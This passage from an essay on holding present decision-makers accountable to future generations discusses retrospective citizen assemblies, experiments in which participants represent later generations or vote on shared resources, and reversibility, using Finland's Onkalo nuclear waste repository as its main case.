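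Tyler John develops the second version in *Securing Political Accountability to Future Generations with Retrospective Accountability*. His example uses a gap of thirty years. With that gap, an assembly that approved the wall in 2026 would receive its bonus from the assembly of 2056, which would have thirty winters of river levels and could see whether the concrete had cracked. The later assembly would know much more than anyone does today, but it still wouldn't know how the wall would perform in the flood of 2126. It might also mistake luck for good planning, because a great flood in 2050 would make even a badly planned wall look like a good decision.

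To reach beyond 2056, John would have each assembly judged by the one 30 years later. The members of 2056 will want a good bonus from the assembly of 2086, so they will judge the wall as they expect that assembly to see it. The assembly of 2086 will be thinking about 2116, and so on. If this works, the members of 2026 have a financial reason to care about people who will be born long after they die.

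Suppose everyone knows that the assembly of 2116 will be the last. Nobody will judge its members, so the scheme gives them no reason to judge the assembly of 2086 fairly. If the assembly of 2086 foresees this, it has no financial reason to please the 2116 assembly or to be fair to the assembly of 2056, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier assembly back to 2026. John concludes that the scheme works only if the second-to-last assembly is confident enough that the last will do its job without being paid to, the assembly before it is confident enough that the second-to-last has this confidence, and so on back to the first. He thinks this is possible, since jurors usually try to reach a fair verdict without a bonus.

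The reasoning cannot start without a known final assembly. John includes a proof by the economist Charlotte Siegmann that members can rationally keep to the scheme for many generations if its chance of collapsing in each generation is low enough.

But the same conditions also allow much worse results. Each assembly does best by rewarding whatever it expects the next to reward. If everyone expects judges to reward plans that look a hundred years ahead, members will make such plans. If everyone expects judges to look only five years ahead, or to give generous bonuses to everybody, those habits can last just as well. This seems to be the chain's weakest point, because no member ever has to ask the residents of 2126 what they think of the plans.

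Another problem is that taxpayers in 2056 may refuse to pay a bonus they never promised, so the council would have to set the money aside now and hope nobody spends it. John suggests that officials who will be dead by then could receive their reward through their children or their reputation, but he admits that nobody knows how well this would motivate them.

No government had set up a futures assembly when John and MacAskill wrote, and they call their second chamber speculative. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, whose advice led to a referendum on abortion, is some evidence that people chosen by lot can handle difficult questions, but it did not test pensions that depend on the opinions of people who are still at school.

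### People who play the part of the future

An easier method is to ask someone now to take the future's side. Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues tested this with students in Japan in *Negotiating with the future* (2017). Each "generation" of three students had to agree whether to take 3,600 yen or 2,700 yen to divide among themselves. If they took the larger sum, both options would be worth 900 yen less for the next three students. Later generations would inherit the loss too, so a group that took the extra 900 yen could cost its successors several times as much.

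In some groups, one of the three students had to negotiate on behalf of the later generations. Of these groups, 60 per cent chose the option that protected later groups, compared with 28 per cent of the groups without such a student. This is a big effect for such a small change, though the students may partly have been doing what they thought the researchers wanted. Researchers have since tried the method in a Japanese municipality, where some groups of residents played a future generation and negotiated with groups representing the present.

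Hauser and colleagues (2014), in *Cooperating with the Future*, changed the voting rule instead. They recruited people online and put them in groups of five, each with a pool of 100 units. Each player could take up to 20. If the five took no more than 50 in total, the pool refilled for the next group; otherwise, every later group got nothing.

When players decided separately, they nearly always destroyed the pool, although about two-thirds of them took no more than their share of 10. One greedy player can be enough to destroy it. If two-thirds of people take 10 and the rest take 20, the chance that all five players in a group take 10 is only about 13 per cent.

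In another version, the players voted on how much to take and everyone received the median, the middle of the five votes. Three moderate players could then restrain two greedy ones, and on the same assumption a group has about a 79 per cent chance of including at least three moderate players. In the experiment the pool consistently survived. Voting also reassured people who were willing to hold back only if others did too. It failed when the result bound just three of the five players, because the other two could still take as much as they liked. A town that votes to protect its river has the same problem if the towns upstream do not.

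Politicians' neglect of the future may therefore come less from selfish voters than from rules that let a few people take too much. But the median vote protects later groups only if most players already want to protect them.

A laboratory experiment with generations that last a few minutes can show whether a rule makes people more generous when they know exactly what their choice will cost somebody else. The next players were real people, and the money was real. But they were alive at the same time as the earlier players and also wanted money, so nobody had to guess what they would prefer.

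The experiments also don't show what happens after the first afternoon. Someone who spent ten years representing the residents of 2126 would meet developers, lose arguments and perhaps get bored. She might also start using the role to promote her own opinions, as a commissioner for future generations might. That would be harder to notice than in the game, where anyone could have noticed a student claiming that later players would prefer less money.

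### Leaving a way back

The council has less need to be right if later residents can cheaply correct its mistakes. For instance, it could pay for foundations wide enough to carry a taller wall, or build an earth bank that a digger could remove in a week. But someone still has to notice the mistake, and keeping a choice open can mean leaving later residents a lot of work.

Nuclear waste is the hardest example of this. Spent fuel from Finland's reactors now sits in pools of water. Later generations can easily move the fuel, reuse it or choose a better method of disposal, but they also have to keep guarding and maintaining the pools. As with the chain of assemblies, this depends on every generation, and a single one that became too poor or too careless could expose many others to radiation.

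At Olkiluoto, on the west coast, the company Posiva has built a repository called Onkalo to end this dependence. According to STUK's *Säteilyturvakeskus puoltaa käyttölupaa käytetyn ydinpolttoaineen loppusijoituslaitokselle* (2026), workers will seal the fuel in canisters of iron and copper, surround them with bentonite clay and leave them permanently in bedrock 400 to 450 metres down. ABC Color's *Finlandia autoriza la apertura del primer almacén permanente de residuos nucleares* (2026) reports Posiva's claim that the seals and a few metres of rock will contain the radiation for at least 100,000 years. Posiva is owned by the two companies whose reactors produce the waste, so much of the cost falls on those who created the danger.

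On 22 October 2026, the Finnish government granted Posiva a licence to operate its used fuel repository, the first such licence in the world. Disposal has not started, and Posiva has given no starting date. According to World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026), Posiva must first finish its tests, and STUK, the Finnish nuclear safety authority, must carry out a final inspection. The licence covers up to 6,500 tonnes of uranium in about 3,300 canisters. Posiva expects to continue disposal until the 2120s, then fill in the tunnels and hand responsibility to the state.

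Nobody can check a claim about the next 100,000 years by waiting. Instead, STUK and its outside experts have spent more than 250 person-years since 2000 supervising Posiva's project and examining the argument for its safety. According to STUK's *Käytetyn ydinpolttoaineen loppusijoitus voi alkaa, kun se tiedetään turvalliseksi*, the main uncertainties remaining in December 2025 concerned long-term safety. Posiva had replaced the clay in its original plans with another material, and STUK still had to assess the effects. By August 2026, STUK was satisfied.

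If STUK is wrong about the clay, people in 2300 will have a much harder time fixing the problem than if the fuel were still in a pool. They would have to discover the problem, dig through hundreds of metres of rock and clay, and handle dangerous canisters. They might also want the fuel for a new kind of reactor. Sealing the tunnels spares them the work of guarding the fuel by making it hard to reach, which also makes it hard for them to do anything else with it.

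French law requires a deep repository for nuclear waste to remain reversible for at least a hundred years, so that later generations can reconsider the plan. This gives people time to discover mistakes, but they have to keep the tunnels safe and pay for monitoring.

Onkalo will also remain open for about a century, because it will take that long to fill, so people not yet born will decide whether to close the last tunnel. Posiva must submit an updated case for Onkalo's long-term safety within ten years and preserve the essential records for the state. This seems a reasonable compromise, because the next few generations keep a chance to change course and people thousands of years from now do not depend on an unbroken line of guards.

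### Effort and aim

The residents of 2126 may wish the council had left them the marsh, even if the engineer's forecasts are accurate for ten years, the concrete passes every test, and small floods stop. Those results would show that the council worked hard and competently, but not that it chose what later residents would want.

Forecasting scores and early indicators can reveal poor work, but they don't test whether the aim was right. Even an accurate index of future flood damage cannot establish that preventing the damage was worth losing the marsh. STUK's 250 person-years also went into checking whether the repository would achieve its aim of keeping radiation away from people, though hardly anyone in any century would think that aim mistaken.

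The student who speaks for later generations can question the council's aim, and might be the first person in the meeting to mention the marsh. But she can't settle whether the aim is right, because she has to imagine what those generations would want. The members of the 2056 assembly could say whether they still agreed with the aim, and they would be speaking for themselves. But they would be speaking seventy years too early, and while thinking about what the next assembly would pay for.

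Only making the work reversible lets the residents of 2126 act on their own opinion. It does not check anyone's effort, since a lazy council can build a removable flood bank a metre too low. The council therefore needs inspections and scored forecasts whatever it builds, and should pay extra for reversibility where people are likely to disagree about the aim. For example, it has good reason to spend more on a bank that residents can remove if they want the marsh again, but much less reason to make the town's sewers easy to remove.
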